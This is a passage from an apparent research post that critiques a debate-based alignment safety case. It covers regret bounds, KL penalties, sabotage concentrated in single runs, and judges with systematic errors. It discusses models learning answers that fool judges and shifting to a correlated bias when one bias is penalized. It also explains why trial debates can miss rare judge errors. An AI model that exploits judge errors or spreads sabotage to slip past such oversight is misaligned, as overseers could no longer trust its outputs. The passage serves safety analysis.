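A regret of 138 over a million decisions is an average of 0.000138 per decision, but the bound doesn't restrict when the losses occur. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in each run and sabotage requires 50 bad ones. At the average rate, each run would have one or two bad actions, but the bound also allows all 138 in a single run. The proof for greedy sampling does limit the loss in each round separately, but that limit includes the factor e^(2η).

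Buhl and colleagues protect against combinations of errors by resetting the datacentre between runs and putting each finished paper through several debates. They also assume that every error is as harmful as possible, since nobody can tell in advance which errors the judges will miss.

The scale of the rewards is also a problem when a single response can be catastrophic. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a severe error is penalized 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the penalty for an ordinary error is at most 0.001. At η = 10, the Gibbs policy then raises the odds of a correct answer over an ordinary error by only 1% relative to the reference policy. Discouraging ordinary errors as strongly as when they lost the full point requires an η of 10,000, which multiplies the KL-UCB bound by 1,000.

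The safety case doesn't cover such high-stakes settings, because retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend it by running debates on candidate actions before the model carries one out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly to alignment safety cases. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers mostly use one to justify a finished system. The same objection applies to a regret bound, because it limits a total loss without identifying what could go wrong.

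### Judges with systematic errors

Judges' random mistakes average out as ratings accumulate, but their systematic ones don't. If judges consistently prefer a persuasive wrong answer, a learner with small regret learns to give that answer, and one with a faster rate learns it sooner. Buhl and colleagues need evidence both that human judgements have limited systematic error and that the AI model simulating the judges reproduces those judgements accurately. They expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of their case.

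*Reward Bias Substitution* shows that correcting a known bias toward one feature can shift the bias to a correlated feature. If judges favour long answers and the developer penalizes length, the model might learn to sound more confident instead. A developer who measures only length can't distinguish this from a real improvement.

The KL penalty offers some protection, which the quantity c measures. Suppose judges overrate 1% of the reference model's answers by 0.5. At η = 10, true quality is at least J minus 0.09. At η = 138, the value that the conversion to plain reward required earlier, the guarantee is only J minus 0.47. A larger η helps the model reach rare honest answers, but also rare answers that fool the judges.

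Buhl and colleagues propose measuring how often judges err by running trial debates on questions with known answers. Such trials could be informative when the penalty is strong. If judges overrate one answer in 100,000 by 0.5, a trial with 1,000 answers would probably miss the error. At η = 10, that error lowers the guarantee by only 0.00015, but with the weaker penalty at η = 138, it lowers the guarantee by 0.42.
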